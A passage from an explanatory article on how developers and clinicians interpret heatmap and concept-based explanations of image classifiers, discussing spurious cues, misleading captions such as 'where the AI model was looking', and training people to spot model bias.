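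Developers are also prone to confirmation bias. In one of the interview studies Müller reviews, some stopped looking for bugs once they found an apparent problem in a few examples. They could then miss a second spurious cue, and they didn't know whether the first affected the whole dataset.

A developer can test a hypothesis by editing some images and loses little if it is wrong, but a clinician with a patient waiting can't run that test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* draws a similar distinction between engineers, who want to know how a model works so that they can debug it, and clinicians, who care more about whether its output makes clinical sense. Its example is a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A list of the model's important features is enough to make a developer suspicious, because the model could make wrong predictions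 if the pattern of religious visits changed, even though the association in the original records was real.

### Wording, warnings and training

The University of Michigan's article describes the heatmaps as showing "where the AI model was looking", a common phrase that can mislead readers. They may conclude that the model ignored the dark parts of the map, as a person looking at the lungs might overlook the collarbones, but a classifier receives every pixel. They may also conclude that the model recognised what was in the highlighted parts, as a radiologist would, when it may have responded only to the brightness of the bones.

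A more accurate caption would name the method and the class: "Grad-CAM gave these regions the highest scores for pneumonia." If someone has run an intervention test, the caption can add the result, for instance that covering the bones lowered the predicted probability from 80 to 30 per cent. Greater accuracy doesn't prove that this wording leads to better decisions. Jabbour and colleagues compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, but didn't compare different descriptions of the same heatmap.

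The evidence is better for adding information about what the model responds to in the highlighted region. In every study Müller found of maps combined with concept-based explanations, people did better than with ordinary maps alone. Some of these explanations showed similar patches from other images. If the patches from ten horse photographs all contain lettering, a viewer no longer has to guess whether the model is responding to a tag or a pale rectangle in the highlighted corner. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show off a new method.

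A general warning seems to help little by itself, since in the dog experiment it helped only the participants who had TCAV scores. Telling people which cue to look for might work better, but someone would have to find the cue first.

Practice with a particular classifier can help. In the leaf experiment, people who studied a few examples with maps became better at predicting the classifier's answers. It is less clear whether similar practice would protect clinicians from a biased model. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, told The Hospitalist that more research is needed on how to train clinicians to recognise the limitations of AI. Jabbour wants developers to check for bias before a model reaches the hospital, when they can still test it on patients of different ages to see whether it detects pneumonia or just old age.
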